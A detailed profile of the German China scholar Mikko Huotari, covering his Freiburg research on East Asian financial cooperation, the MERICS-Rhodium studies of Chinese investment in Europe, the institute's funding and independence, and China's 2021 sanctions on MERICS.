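# Mikko Huotari: China scholar and executive director of MERICS

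## Education and career up to 2019

Mikko Huotari (born 1981) is a German political scientist and the executive director of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin. He works on Chinese foreign policy, China's economic relations with Europe, and how states use trade and investment to compete. He has been a member of the China Commission since January 2026, according to his speaker biography at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The German parliament, the Bundestag, set up this expert body to review security-relevant economic relations with China.

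Much of his influence on European China policy comes from his institute, MERICS, a non-profit that researches contemporary China. The private foundation Stiftung Mercator founded it in 2013 and still provides most of its funding. According to Stiftung Mercator's *Explaining China*, MERICS experts have spoken at hearings in the German and British parliaments and the US Congress. In *Mikko Huotari* (2023), the news service Table.Media described MERICS as the leading German think tank on China.

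The European debate about China is largely about how much economic dependence is too much, and the two positions are known as decoupling and de-risking. Decoupling means breaking economic or technological ties with China broadly, in harmless areas as well as risky ones. De-risking means reducing only those dependencies that the Chinese government could use for pressure, or whose sudden loss would do serious harm, while other trade continues. Under de-risking, a country that buys its industrial magnets and garden furniture from China would look for a second supplier of magnets or build up a stock, and keep buying the furniture. Under decoupling, it would buy both elsewhere. The distinction is less clear in practice, because someone has to decide which dependencies are risky, and a long enough list would come close to decoupling. The German government made de-risking official policy in its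 2023 China Strategy.

### Freiburg, Nanjing and Shanghai

According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Huotari, 2013), Huotari finished a master's degree in political science, public law (European and international) and musicology at the University of Freiburg in July 2009. He took a diploma in piano teaching at the city's University of Music the same month.

All of Huotari's degrees are from Freiburg, though MERICS writes in its short biography that he studied "in Freiburg, Nanjing and Shanghai". He spent 2004–05 studying Chinese in Nanjing on a scholarship from the German National Merit Foundation. During that year he also interned at the German-Chinese Law Institute in Nanjing and then at the German Embassy in Beijing. From September 2012 to February 2013 he did doctoral research at Fudan University in Shanghai on a Chinese government scholarship. By then he rated his Chinese as "good" for reading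 and speaking, a step below his English, French and Spanish.

He had worked in Freiburg's department of international relations since 2007, first as a research assistant and from 2009 as a research associate, and he began his doctorate there in April 2010. He taught mostly about China's behaviour abroad, including an introduction to the analysis of Chinese foreign policy in the winter of 2010–11 and a course on China in Asia in 2012. He also taught several seminars at Studienhaus Wiesneck, an institute for political education. His first book, written in German, was about how to analyse the effects of foreign policy and appeared in 2012.

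### Who lends when a currency collapses

A profile in the online magazine ChinaFile, last updated in June 2016, still listed regional financial and monetary cooperation in East Asia among his research subjects. In practice, this subject concerns what happens when a country runs out of dollars. Companies and banks in emerging economies often borrow in dollars. If foreign investors leave, the local currency falls, dollar debts become harder to repay, and the central bank can exhaust its reserves defending the exchange rate. The country then needs a lender, who can set conditions on the loan.

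Thailand reached that point in July 1997, and the crisis spread to Indonesia, South Korea and Malaysia. In *Practices of Financial Regionalism and the Negotiation of Community in East Asia*, Huotari (2012) traced how governments in the region responded. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the global lender of last resort in which the United States has great influence, organised large rescues, but many in the region thought its policy conditions made matters worse. The United States put no money of its own into the Thai package, while Japan put in more than the IMF. Japan then proposed a $100 billion Asian Monetary Fund that would not include the United States, and offered to provide half the money. The plan soon failed because the United States resisted it and China, which Japan had not consulted, did not support it.

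Instead, the finance ministers of the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), China, Japan and South Korea, a group known as ASEAN+3, met in the Thai city of Chiang Mai in May 2000. They agreed to build a network of currency swaps between pairs of countries, called the Chiang Mai Initiative. In such a swap, a central bank that is short of dollars exchanges its own currency for dollars and agrees to reverse the exchange later. This is in effect a short-term loan with the borrower's currency as security.

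A borrower could draw only about a tenth of its swap line freely, or $100 million of a $1 billion line. To get the rest, it had to accept an IMF programme and its conditions. Huotari's explanation of why governments that resented the IMF wrote it into their own arrangement is one of the more useful parts of the paper. The link made a second American veto less likely. It also protected the probable lenders, China and Japan, who wanted their money back and had no regional body that could inspect a borrower's finances. China and South Korea also liked that it limited Japanese leadership.

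Huotari described the network as a hidden hierarchy, in which every member took part under a common name but the actual bargains were bilateral and unequal. On his reading of Japanese finance ministry data for 2009, only Japan and China stood to lend more than they might borrow, with Japan ahead, and South Korea was the largest potential recipient. China's swaps with ASEAN countries ran one way, from China to them, often with the full sum tied to the IMF, while the swaps between China and Japan had no IMF link.

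From this, Huotari argued more broadly that governments build a regional community by first settling who belongs, who lends, who borrows and who decides. In his account, talk of a common identity comes afterwards, to justify the result or sometimes to hide it. He allowed that such bargaining requires some minimum of trust. Many scholars of Asian regionalism held instead that a community needs a shared identity first, and doubted that East Asia had one. Huotari described the community that had emerged there as "nascent but fragile".

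The case is persuasive on motives but weaker on results. Huotari pointed out that governments create emergency credit lines hoping never to use them, so disuse does not prove failure. That is fair, but disuse doesn't prove success either. The main evidence that the arrangement mattered is therefore the number of agreements, their terms and the regular meetings around them.

### The dissertation

His doctoral thesis covered the same events with China at the centre. The library record gives its title as *China, Southeast Asia and the transformation of the East Asian financial and monetary order* (2015) and the period covered as 1997 to 2012; the thesis is in English and runs to 397 pages. Other sources shorten or alter the title. The University of Freiburg's list of theses supervised by Jürgen Rüland, *Dissertationen und Habilitationen unter Betreuung von Prof. Dr. Jürgen Rüland*, omits Southeast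 Asia and starts the period in 1998. The library's wording is safer to cite because it describes the thesis as submitted. Rüland is a political scientist at Freiburg, and most of the dissertations on his list deal with Southeast Asia, which helps to explain why Huotari approached China through its neighbours.

Huotari asked how China, a marginal actor in the region's finances at the time of the 1997 crisis, had become the decisive force behind financial and monetary cooperation there fifteen years later. A summary in *Die Nachwuchsförderpreise 2016* (2016), a University of Freiburg booklet on that year's prizes for young researchers, describes how he studied this. He combined process tracing (following a chain of decisions closely enough to see what led to what), a numerical measure of how central each economy was to the region, and an interpretive study of which governments others accepted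 as having authority. In an approach he called "eclectic", he examined how power, interest and identity worked together rather than choosing one of them as the explanation.

He argued, against sceptics, that both the regional arrangements and China's part in them mattered. He also found that Chinese leadership was uneven, taking different forms in different fields of cooperation depending on China's domestic politics, the development of its financial system, and its foreign policy priorities.

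The second conclusion seems more durable. The first depends partly on what one expects of arrangements that were still new in 2012, and the thesis ends with ways Chinese leadership might deepen. The second can be tested, because if a government's reach in foreign finance depends on the state of its banks and markets at home, changes in them should affect that reach. Huotari had already tried out a version of this idea with the political scientist Sandra Heep in a paper for a Vienna conference in November 2013, and it leads towards his later articles and reports on Chinese finance and investment.

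The thesis won the Arnold-Bergstraesser Prize, worth €2,000, in October 2016. The prize booklet lists him as "M.A.", although the library dates the thesis to 2015. MERICS states that he holds a PhD from Freiburg. London Speaker Bureau's profile, which already calls him director of MERICS, describes him as still working on the doctorate, but this is plainly out of date.

### An argument about method

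While working on his doctorate, Huotari coordinated the methodology programme of Freiburg's Southeast Asian studies centre, which the federal research ministry funded. The programme dealt with an old disagreement in universities between economists and political scientists, who look for general rules that should hold in any country, and regional specialists, who learn a region's languages and history and tend to distrust such rules. Each side can think the other's work misses the point, and a department with few posts may have to choose between them.

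In 2014, Palgrave Macmillan published *Methodology and Research Practice in Southeast Asian Studies*, which Huotari edited with Rüland and the anthropologist Judith Schlehe. According to the University of Freiburg's announcement, the book covers methods ranging from econometrics and text analysis to fieldwork and research in partnership with local people. In the introduction, which he wrote, Huotari argued for a middle position based on "situated methodologies", meaning methods that meet the standards of a discipline and also suit the place under study. He thought the conflict between general theory and regional knowledge was sharpest in his own subject, political science, where it had largely become a dispute between statistics and qualitative research.

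Kikue Hamayotsu, a political scientist at Northern Illinois University, reviewed *Methodology and Research Practice in Southeast Asian Studies* for *Contemporary Southeast Asia* and found much in it to support the middle position (Hamayotsu 2015). One chapter used corruption research from the region to improve general theory about why particular kinds of corruption arise in particular places. Others combined numbers with case studies without much trouble. Her main criticism was that if working researchers already cross the divide, a book that dwells on it gives it too much importance, and she thought the volume neglected the harder task of building theory through careful comparison between countries. The objection has some force, at least for the introduction, whose framing depends on the divide being deep.

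### From programme head to deputy director

The best available date for Huotari's arrival at MERICS is 2014, which comes from London Speaker Bureau; MERICS itself gives no date. Other evidence fits. The University of Freiburg's *Mikko Huotari*, a staff profile from his last period there, shows him lecturing with Rüland in the winter term of 2013–14 and holding a workshop on area studies in January 2014. MERICS's *The path to a European perspective on China* counts him as part of the original team under the founding director, Sebastian Heilmann, which probably means he joined within a year or so of the institute's opening in 2013.

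He ran the programme that dealt with China's relations with the outside world, though sources disagree on its name. ChinaFile called it "Foreign Policy and Economic Relations" in 2016, Stiftung Mercator (2018) called it "Foreign Relations" in a joint announcement with MERICS, and London Speaker Bureau calls it "Geoeconomics and International Security". The foundation's version is the closest to an official one. Most likely, a single programme changed its name as its work widened. The work did widen beyond topics such as currency swaps, and by July 2017 Huotari was first author of a MERICS paper on military and security matters, *China's Emergence as a Global Security Actor* (Huotari, Gaspers and colleagues, 2017).

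In 2017/18 he was a guest scholar at the University of California in San Diego. The university's 21st Century China Center was then working with MERICS on how to review Chinese purchases of high-technology firms, a question that both American and European governments had begun to ask. According to the centre's *2018 Annual Report* (2018), the two institutions brought regulators, researchers and industry experts together in Washington in February 2018, with officials from the United States, Canada, the European Union and Japan. The centre also lists Huotari among its speakers that year.

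In May 2018 Stiftung Mercator announced new leadership for MERICS. Heilmann was returning to his chair at Trier University for personal reasons. Frank Pieke, an anthropologist and professor of Chinese studies at Leiden, would become research director and chief executive on 1 August, with Huotari as his deputy and Bettina Bubnys continuing as chief financial officer. A selection committee had recommended the candidates. The foundation said it wanted Pieke for his international academic reputation and Huotari for continuity. MERICS then had nearly 30 permanent staff and had received about €33 million from the foundation since 2013.

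Pieke and Huotari called their perspectives "complementary". Pieke wanted to understand China "on Chinese terms", which for him meant starting with the Communist Party and how it had changed, while Huotari said that he always began with "what China's actions mean for Europe and the world". Huotari's answer reflects his Freiburg training, since his thesis had also studied China largely through its effects on other countries. His approach suits policy advice, because a minister in Berlin usually has to decide how to respond to a Chinese investment or export rule, whatever its origins in party politics. But it can make Chinese decisions seem to be mainly about Europe when many have domestic causes, as Huotari had found for finance in his dissertation.

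He stayed in the deputy's post through 2019, and that year he also joined the German-Chinese Dialogue Forum as one of its 15 German representatives. According to MERICS, he became executive director on 1 February 2020.

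## Research on Chinese finance and investment

### Financial power outside the IMF

Huotari's dissertation examined China's importance in one region's finances. In 2014 he extended this work to the global financial system in an article for the journal *Global Policy*, written with Thilo Hanemann. Hanemann, who became his most frequent collaborator, led research on cross-border investment at Rhodium Group, an economic research firm in New York.

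In *Emerging Powers and Change in the Global Financial Order*, Huotari and Hanemann (2014) compared the financial power of Brazil, Russia, India and China on four points: how autonomous each country had become, what its government wanted, what its financial system was capable of, and how "power brokers" below the national government behaved in global markets. They considered an emerging economy's position inside the IMF and the World Bank too narrow a measure, since a country that no longer needs those institutions has gained power even if its voting share stays the same.

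They concluded that these countries had already used their growing autonomy to develop alternatives for crisis lending and development aid. They were pessimistic about closer cooperation among the four, whose preferences already differed widely and would probably diverge further. In July of the same year, the four governments and South Africa agreed on a joint development bank and a $100 billion reserve pool for crises. The pessimism was still defensible, because governments can share a bank and a credit line while disagreeing about most other financial questions.

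That October, Huotari returned to the subject in *China's Shadow Foreign Policy* (2014), a MERICS paper by Sebastian Heilmann, Moritz Rudolf, Huotari and Johannes Buckow. They argued that China was building institutions parallel to the existing ones. It was financing additional channels, some complementary and some competing, which would make it less dependent on institutions dominated by the United States. China remained active in the established organisations, and they did not think it wanted to leave or destroy them.

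Their main evidence was an inventory of 22 entries in six policy areas, most of them listed with an established counterpart. It pairs the new Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) with the Asian Development Bank, the card company UnionPay with Visa and MasterCard, and a planned Chinese system for international payments with the existing ones. It lists the Chiang Mai Initiative, by then a common pool of $240 billion, as a parallel to the IMF.

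The inventory is convincing for finance but much less so elsewhere. It includes the International Telecommunication Union, which is a United Nations agency, and the Nicaragua Canal, which was never built. It also includes two investment treaties that China was negotiating with the United States and the EU, which fit poorly in an order meant to bypass Western governments. Even the Chiang Mai pool was only partly Chinese, as Heilmann and colleagues acknowledged when they put China level with Japan there.

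Their policy advice has held up better. They warned that trying to keep China out of international rule-making would almost certainly backfire, and suggested that Western governments consider joining selected projects, including the AIIB. Germany, France and Britain joined the bank the next year.

### Which deals count

Huotari's most widely used research is a series of reports by MERICS and Rhodium on Chinese foreign direct investment (FDI) in Europe. FDI gives a foreign owner lasting influence over a business. The owner can buy an existing company or build something new, such as a factory (a greenfield project).

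The series began in June 2015 because the official figures were poor. For 2013, China's commerce ministry reported €3.4 billion of Chinese direct investment in the EU, while the preliminary figure from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, was €1 billion. The Chinese data came out about nine months late and the European data up to two years late. *Chinese FDI in Europe and Germany* (Hanemann and Huotari 2015) used a dataset that Rhodium had built from individual transactions, which showed €6 billion for 2013.

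Rhodium's researchers find deals in commercial databases, company reports, regulatory filings, news stories and similar sources. They count an acquisition only if it gives the buyer more than 10% of a company's equity or votes, and they record it only after the deal is complete, under the completion date. They add a greenfield project when building starts and record the spending in the years it occurs. The minimum transaction size was €1 million in 2015, but the latest edition counts only transactions above $5 million. If the parties don't publish a price, Rhodium estimates one from the number of employees, the revenue or the value of similar projects.

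The researchers also trace each buyer back to its ultimate owner, which explains much of the gap between their figures and the official ones. Suppose a company in Shanghai sets up a holding company in Luxembourg, which then buys a German machine maker. Official statistics may record one investment from China in Luxembourg and another from Luxembourg in Germany. Rhodium records a Chinese investment in Germany.

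The remaining differences are in accounting. If the machine maker has €50 million of debt that the buyer takes over, Rhodium records €250 million. If the buyer sells half the firm two years later, Rhodium, unlike official statistics, does not subtract the money that flows back to China. Its totals are therefore a good guide to what Chinese companies are buying and building, but they overstate the net new capital Europe has received. Hanemann and Huotari warned that their figures were not directly comparable with official FDI statistics.

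### Midea buys KUKA

The best-known deal in the series is the Chinese appliance manufacturer Midea's purchase of KUKA, a German maker of industrial robots. It meets the criteria for inclusion because the buyer was a mainland Chinese company, the target was in the EU, and the stake was far above 10%. *Record Flows and Growing Imbalances* (Hanemann and Huotari, 2017) lists the deal under Germany and industrial machinery for 2016, at €4.4 billion.

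The KUKA takeover made up 40% of all Chinese investment in Germany that year and about an eighth of the EU total. It also accounted for most of the record €5.6 billion of Chinese investment in the EU's industrial machinery sector. That figure fell to €0.4 billion in 2017, when no large takeover followed, so the drop alone does not show that Chinese investors had lost interest in European machinery.

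The rules can also leave out very large sums. In *EU-China FDI*, Hanemann and Huotari (2018) excluded Chinese stakes in Daimler and Deutsche Bank because they were below 10%. They also left the €38 billion takeover of the seed and pesticide company Syngenta out of the EU total for 2017 because Syngenta is Swiss. That purchase was worth more than all the deals they counted combined.

### The peak and the decline

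The table gives the yearly totals for the EU and the United Kingdom. The totals for 2014 to 2017 are the figures first published, and the 2015 figure is calculated from the growth rate reported a year later.

| Year | Chinese FDI (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 14 |
| 2015 | about 20 |
| 2016 | 35 |
| 2017 | 30 |
| 2024 | 10.1 |
| 2025 | 16.8 |

The summary of the 2018 edition also gives €35 billion for 2017, but this must be a mistake, since the main text gives €30 billion, a fall of 17%. Later revisions seem to have raised the peak. BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, summarised the newest edition in *China's direct investments in Europe rose significantly last year* (2026), reporting that Chinese companies invested more than €40 billion in each of the two peak years.

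The boom ended mainly because of decisions in Beijing. Money leaving China in 2016 drained the central bank's reserves and pushed down the currency, so regulators began to block purchases abroad that they considered irrational. They were hardest on private conglomerates, and state-owned and sovereign investors' share of Chinese investment in Europe rose from 35% to 68% in a year. Hanemann, Huotari and Kratz (2019) found that China's global investment had fallen further in most regions in 2018, and concluded that 2017 had not been an exception.

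In 2015 Hanemann and Huotari opened a paper with a projection that China's foreign assets would triple to almost $20 trillion by 2020, which assumed that Beijing would free the movement of capital by then. They described such projections as "far from unrealistic". In January 2017 they foresaw that the boom would not repeat itself that year, but still expected the forces behind it to strengthen. Chinese investment in Europe then fell for seven years in a row. The emphasis on Chinese domestic politics in Huotari's dissertation could have suggested more caution.

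Huotari helped to start the series and wrote its early editions with Hanemann. Agatha Kratz of Rhodium joined them in 2019. Kratz is the first author of the two most recent editions, and Huotari is not an author of either. Max Zenglein and Andreas Mischer of MERICS contributed to *Chinese Investment Rebounds Despite Growing Frictions* (Kratz, Zenglein and colleagues, 2025), and Mischer was the only MERICS contributor to the May 2026 edition.

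*Chinese Investment Rises to 7-Year High* (Kratz, Mischer and colleagues, 2026) puts Chinese investment in Europe at €16.8 billion in 2025, 67% more than in 2024. Acquisitions fell from 94% of the total in 2017 to 47% in 2025, when greenfield investment reached a record €8.9 billion. Hungary received the most investment (€3.9 billion), ahead of Germany and France. The car industry received 45% of the total, nearly all of it for electric vehicles and their batteries.

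The record may not last, because companies announced only €5.2 billion of new greenfield projects in 2025, down from €16.9 billion in 2023. Kratz and colleagues think Chinese firms increasingly prefer to export. China shipped 922,000 vehicles to Europe in 2025, while the three new Chinese car plants in Hungary and Spain should make about 215,000 a year at first. European politicians worried in 2016 that Chinese companies were buying too many European factories, but many now worry that Chinese companies will sell to Europe without building any factories there.

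### The case for reciprocity

In 2016, during the boom, Chinese companies invested €35.1 billion in Europe, while European companies invested only €7.7 billion in China, according to DW's *Record China outbound investment* (2017). Many Europeans concluded from this gap that the relationship lacked reciprocity, meaning that their firms did not get the access in China that Chinese firms had in Europe.

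European governments disagreed about how much this mattered. Seaman, Huotari and Otero-Iglesias (2017) introduced *Chinese Investment in Europe*, a collection of country studies by European think tanks. The chapter on Sweden describes openness to Chinese investment, while the one on Britain describes growing controversy over it. John Seaman worked at the French Institute of International Relations and Miguel Otero-Iglesias at the Elcano Royal Institute in Madrid.

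In 2018 Hanemann and Huotari tried to find firmer evidence for the complaint, because they thought the debate relied on emotion and little evidence. They used an OECD index that rates legal restrictions on foreign investment from 0 (open) to 1 (closed). China scored 0.33 for 2016, among the highest in the world, and was more restrictive than the EU in every sector except property. The index covers only formal rules, but in surveys more than half of European companies in China had also reported for four years running that they were treated worse than Chinese competitors.

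Cars were their clearest example. A European manufacturer that wanted to produce in China needed a Chinese partner, could not hold a majority in the joint venture, and was expected to share technology, whereas a Chinese manufacturer could buy a European one outright. More than half of German car investment in China since 2000 had gone into ventures the German side did not control, while 89% of Chinese car investment in Germany gave the Chinese investor control.

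They also looked at the largest Chinese takeovers in the EU and asked whether a European company could have made the same purchase in China. They concluded that roughly three out of four "could not have happened the other way around". Their own list doesn't quite support that figure. It covers 17 deals worth $1 billion or more, all from October 2015 or later. Chinese law would have barred or restricted a European buyer in three of them: an online games company, a data-centre operator and a cinema chain. In seven others, including KUKA, the purchase would have been legal, but they judged it unlikely to win approval. They found no legal restriction in the remaining seven. The blocked or unlikely deals therefore come to ten out of 17, or 59%, and only about half by value. Seven of those ten also depend on a guess, though probably a well-informed one, about what Chinese officials would have done.

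Hanemann and Huotari argued that the gap was unfair and that it weakened public support in Europe for open trade with any country. They said it could also make markets less efficient, because a company with a protected home market might outbid or take over a more productive foreign rival.

One objection is that investment flows are a poor measure of openness, because they depend on growth, exchange rates and the timing of a few large deals. China and Europe had each invested about €132 billion in the other between 2000 and 2017. Hanemann and Huotari accepted that flows are rarely balanced. The objection has since grown stronger, because Chinese investment in Europe collapsed after Beijing restricted it, so flows changed without China having to open its own market. The OECD index and the rules on joint ventures are better evidence of unequal access than the annual totals that made headlines.

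Another objection is that Europe benefits from foreign investment whatever China does at home, so blocking it would mostly hurt Europeans. The EU treaties reflect this view, since they extend free movement of capital to countries outside the EU without requiring the same in return. Huotari had some sympathy with this objection. In 2015 he and Hanemann had reviewed more than 1,000 deals and found no evidence that Chinese investment damaged local employment or innovation.

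This partly explains why their recommendations were milder than their diagnosis. They wanted China to become as open as Europe, and saw making Europe as closed as China as a last resort that the distortions did not yet justify. They proposed using access to European public contracts as leverage. They called it "wrong and dangerous" for politicians to present the EU's planned security screening of foreign investment as a way to level the playing field. If governments blocked purchases for economic reasons in the name of security, China would be more likely to retaliate, and other countries might follow.

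The EU has since moved closer to what they advised against. The Industrial Accelerator Act, proposed in early 2026, would attach conditions to investments in key sectors when the investor's home country accounts for more than 40% of world production. This would mostly affect Chinese clean-technology firms. The broader aim is to secure local jobs and technology transfers, similar to what China long demanded of European carmakers. Kratz and colleagues warn that the rules could deter Chinese companies from investing in Europe at all.

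### The investment agreement and after

Hanemann and Huotari's preferred solution was a treaty, the Comprehensive Agreement on Investment (CAI), which the EU and China had been negotiating since 2013. They wanted it to open every sector of the Chinese economy to European investors except those on a short "negative list". In 2015 they called a robust agreement the highest priority. In 2018 they still considered it the most elegant solution, but they doubted that China would carry out difficult reforms and advised EU leaders to prepare for the talks to "go nowhere".

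The two sides reached an agreement in principle in December 2020. In May 2021 the European Parliament froze its work on ratification after China imposed sanctions on several of its members and on MERICS. Hanemann and Huotari had been right in 2018 to be pessimistic about the outcome, but the cause was largely different from what they had expected. They had foreseen trouble over the length of the negative list and the Communist Party's influence on companies. The negotiators got past these problems, at least on paper, and a dispute over human rights then stopped the agreement. Nobody has been able to find out whether a treaty would have changed how Chinese officials treat European firms, as the whole strategy required.

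By 2022 Huotari was writing less about access and more about risk. That year he and Sébastien Jean, an economist at the Conservatoire National des Arts et Métiers in Paris, wrote *Bolstering Europe's Economic Strategy vis-à-vis China* for the French Council of Economic Analysis, which advises the French government. Huotari and Jean (2022) argued that the EU should reduce its vulnerabilities, build or defend strong positions in strategic sectors, and give its institutions the capacity to do both under one policy. They wanted to keep Europe's economic ties with China but make the relationship "more balanced and safer". In the same month, the council published a companion study of EU-China economic relations that the two wrote with K. Parra Ramirez and M. Péron.

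The word "balanced" still belongs to the reciprocity debate, and "safer" points towards what European governments soon called de-risking. The two aims can conflict. A European chemical company that gets full access to the Chinese market may build a large plant there, which gives its home country more to lose in a crisis. The plant would be a success in terms of reciprocity, but a government trying to reduce its exposure might prefer that the company had built it elsewhere.

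*Three Franco-German Priorities for Europe's China Policy*, an article by Huotari and François Godement, a China specialist at the Institut Montaigne in Paris, lists economic security, innovation and coordination on the Asia-Pacific as priorities. They wrote it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which they saw as a reminder that China was not the most direct geopolitical threat to Europe. They still considered Beijing's support for Russia a direct challenge to European security.

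## Directing MERICS since 2020

Huotari became executive director of MERICS on 1 February 2020, after Frank Pieke resigned at the end of January. Pieke had led the institute for only 18 months. Stiftung Mercator attributed his resignation to "differences in opinion about the strategic development of MERICS" but did not explain what they were. Bettina Bubnys remained chief financial officer. In 2022, Huotari and Jean argued that Europe should reduce its vulnerabilities.

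The foundation added that Huotari and Bubnys would advance the institute's "Europeanization". This was probably not the point of conflict, because Pieke had wanted something similar. When he took over in 2018, MERICS reported that he and Huotari planned to help Europeans coordinate and share what they knew about China. Their different approaches to China may have contributed to the conflict, but that is only a guess.

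Huotari was still director on 29 June 2026, according to the institute's entry in the German lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). He now runs MERICS with Ursula Noack, who is in charge of finance and operations and was previously managing director of the Berlin Social Science Center.

### Who pays for the institute

Stiftung Mercator is the only shareholder of MERICS and was its sole funder from 2013 to 2018. For 2019 to 2023, the institute also had to find other public and private money, according to an earlier version of MERICS's *Governance*. Stiftung Mercator has committed €12 million for 2024 to 2028, or €2.4 million a year.

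It was probably more generous at the start. In *President of Europe's Largest "China Research Centre" Departs*, in the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times, Qing Mu and Zhang Beixin (2018) put its planned spending at €18.4 million by early 2018, which would be well over €3 million a year. If they were right, the €33 million the foundation mentioned in 2018 must cover the whole decade to 2023, including money it had not yet paid.

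MERICS had an income of €3.9 million and an average of 38 employees in 2025, according to accounts audited by Dr. Wassermann Audit. The lobby register lists the largest grants for that year.

| Funder | Amount in 2025 (€) |
|---|---|
| Stiftung Mercator | about 2.14 million |
| German Foreign Office | 460,000–470,000 |
| German research ministry | 160,000–170,000 |
| British Foreign Office | 150,000–160,000 |
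| European Commission | 40,000–50,000 |

The federal government decided in 2024 to give MERICS €500,000 a year through the German Foreign Office. This institutional funding pays for running the institute rather than for a particular project. The register links it to the government's 2023 China Strategy.

Companies contribute little to MERICS's budget. According to MERICS, it had 56 paying members at the end of 2024, 24 of them from the private sector, and all membership fees totalled about €240,000. No single member paid more than 0.5% of the budget in 2023. With fees this small, it seems unlikely that a German carmaker could buy a favourable report through its membership.

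The accounts also show that MERICS lost about €200,000 in 2024 and €348,000 in 2025. The 2025 loss reduced its equity from €813,000 to €465,000, and another of that size would leave about €116,000. Its owner, Stiftung Mercator, could easily cover such a gap, but this would make the institute more dependent on the foundation.

### How independent is it?

MERICS protects its research with written rules. It refuses money from anti-democratic actors and from anyone who seeks to control the direction or findings of its work. It keeps sole editorial control and does not lobby for specific legislation. An advisory board and a council of outside academics advise the management.

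These rules are sensible, but some related arrangements are less satisfactory. Frank Hartmann, head of the Foreign Office's Asia and Pacific division, sits on the advisory board of MERICS, which his ministry funds and which comments on German China policy. The register lists one of the two projects the British government paid for in 2025 only as internal and confidential, although MERICS requires that agreements with funders not inhibit the free dissemination of results. There may be a harmless explanation, such as a private briefing that draws on published work, but outsiders can't check it.

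MERICS had an even closer tie to its owner, Stiftung Mercator, from May 2024 until Noack's arrival, when Markus Piduhn was both an executive director of the foundation and interim chief financial officer of the institute. It is not unusual for an owner to lend a subsidiary a finance director during a vacancy. These ties mean that the institute's independence depends a good deal on the foundation's restraint, though they do not show that the foundation has interfered with a publication. Pieke's departure would be a more telling example of this dependence if his disagreement was with the foundation, but the announcement left that open.

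### Europeanization and technology

Europeanization has largely meant comparing European countries and working with researchers from outside Germany. The clearest example is the institute's Europe-China Resilience Audit, which uses 52 indicators on the economy, politics, security and society to assess how vulnerable eleven countries are to Chinese pressure. Specialists from each country reviewed the accompanying profiles, the latest of which appear in MERICS's *Profiling European countries' resilience towards China* (2026).

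The Chinese company Huawei accounted for roughly 67% of Czechia's 5G network equipment in 2024, the highest share among the eleven countries compared. Czechia's imports from China and Hong Kong, equal to 12.65% of its GDP, were also the highest. Such a comparison could show a Czech minister that the country is unusually exposed, although the import figure is a blunt measure because it counts garden furniture the same way as industrial magnets.

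Europeanization has changed the budget less. The European Commission contributes a little over 1% of the institute's income, while Stiftung Mercator and the two German ministries together provide about 70%.

Before 2020, MERICS had already worked with American researchers on Chinese purchases of high-technology firms. Under Huotari, it has begun to monitor China's technology development over the long term, partly with public money. One project for the German research ministry follows China's progress in critical technologies, including AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum technology. Another examines how China wants to use civilian research for its military, and what Europe contributes.

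In June 2026, lead analyst Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau contributed an example of this work to MERICS's *Outbound investment protections + Expanded export controls + Xi in Pyongyang*. The EU wants Chinese companies to bring advanced technology to Europe in exchange for access to its market. Six Chinese experts from state-sponsored think tanks, led by Xianke Peng, had published a list of 23 technologies whose export they thought China should restrict most urgently. Both their list and the EU's include the core technology for the next generation of solar cells and synthetic biology techniques for developing new medicines. If the Chinese government followed the experts' advice, a Chinese solar company might still build a factory in Europe but need a licence to bring its best technology.

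It is harder to judge how seriously to take the proposal. Peng described it as an academic exploration. MERICS replied that several earlier papers in the same journal, the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, had helped prepare China's 2025 restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. Groenewegen-Lau concluded that policymakers in Beijing "see global innovation networks as instruments of national power". The precedent is a good reason to read the journal closely, but it would be stronger evidence if one also knew how many of the journal's proposals the government had ignored.

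### The sanctions of March 2021

Huotari had been in charge for just over a year when China imposed sanctions on MERICS. On 22 March 2021 EU foreign ministers had adopted sanctions against eleven people and four entities for human rights abuses in six countries (Council of the EU, *Foreign Affairs Council, 22 March 2021*, 2021). The targets included four officials in Xinjiang, the region in western China where the authorities had detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims.

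China retaliated the same day with sanctions on ten people and four entities. The people included five members of the European Parliament and the researcher Adrian Zenz, known for his work on the detention camps. The entities were MERICS, a Danish foundation, a committee of the EU Council and a subcommittee of the European Parliament. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) accused them all of harming Chinese interests and maliciously spreading "lies and disinformation", but gave no examples.

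The ministry barred "the individuals concerned" and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao. It also restricted them, and any companies and institutions associated with them, from doing business with China. It did not explain what this meant for the employees of a sanctioned institute. Times Higher Education's *China steps up targeting of European academics* (2021) treated the measure as an entry ban on all of the institute's researchers, then more than 30, and Huotari later did the same.

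In a short statement, MERICS (2021) regretted the decision, rejected the allegations, promised to continue with "fact-based analysis" and said it wanted to keep creating opportunities for dialogue. Huotari took a similar line five weeks later in the MERICS podcast *Mikko Huotari on Germany's relations with China*, which covered upcoming talks between the German and Chinese governments. He complained that too little had happened on key questions of cooperation even though economic ties were deepening. His response was restrained, given that China had just accused his institute of lying, and it left room for later contact.

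Thorsten Benner, who directs the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, told Times Higher Education that sanctions on an entire research institute were "something entirely new" and that China meant to intimidate other scholars. He knew of a conference organiser who had already withdrawn an invitation to one of the sanctioned researchers. Directors of European research institutes published a joint statement of solidarity.

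Four scholars at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington wrote that China was closing the door to "genuine scholarly exchange" if it required foreign researchers to agree with its positions, VOA (2021) reported. China blocked the CSIS website a day after they published the piece. One of the four, Scott Kennedy, told the South China Morning Post that the timing looked like more than a coincidence.

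### An approach that came too late

In November 2021 some former Chinese officials visited Europe, and one of them, a former ambassador, met representatives of MERICS. Kinling Lo reported the meeting in the South China Morning Post article *China's olive branch to sanctioned German think tank 'poorly timed'*, relying on anonymous sources because neither the institute nor the Chinese embassy would confirm it. According to Lo, the two sides discussed the sanctions, and two people briefed on the meeting thought Beijing wanted to step back from them. The visit, which coincided with an EU agreement to extend its own sanctions, produced no results.

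If Lo's sources were right, Beijing was prepared to lift the sanctions on MERICS within months, without any change in the institute's research. This suggests that the sanctions were mainly a bargaining chip in the dispute with the EU, and would explain why MERICS could do little to get them lifted.

The ban was still in force in November 2023. Huotari told Table.Media that month that it was "not foreseeable" when his staff could travel to China again.

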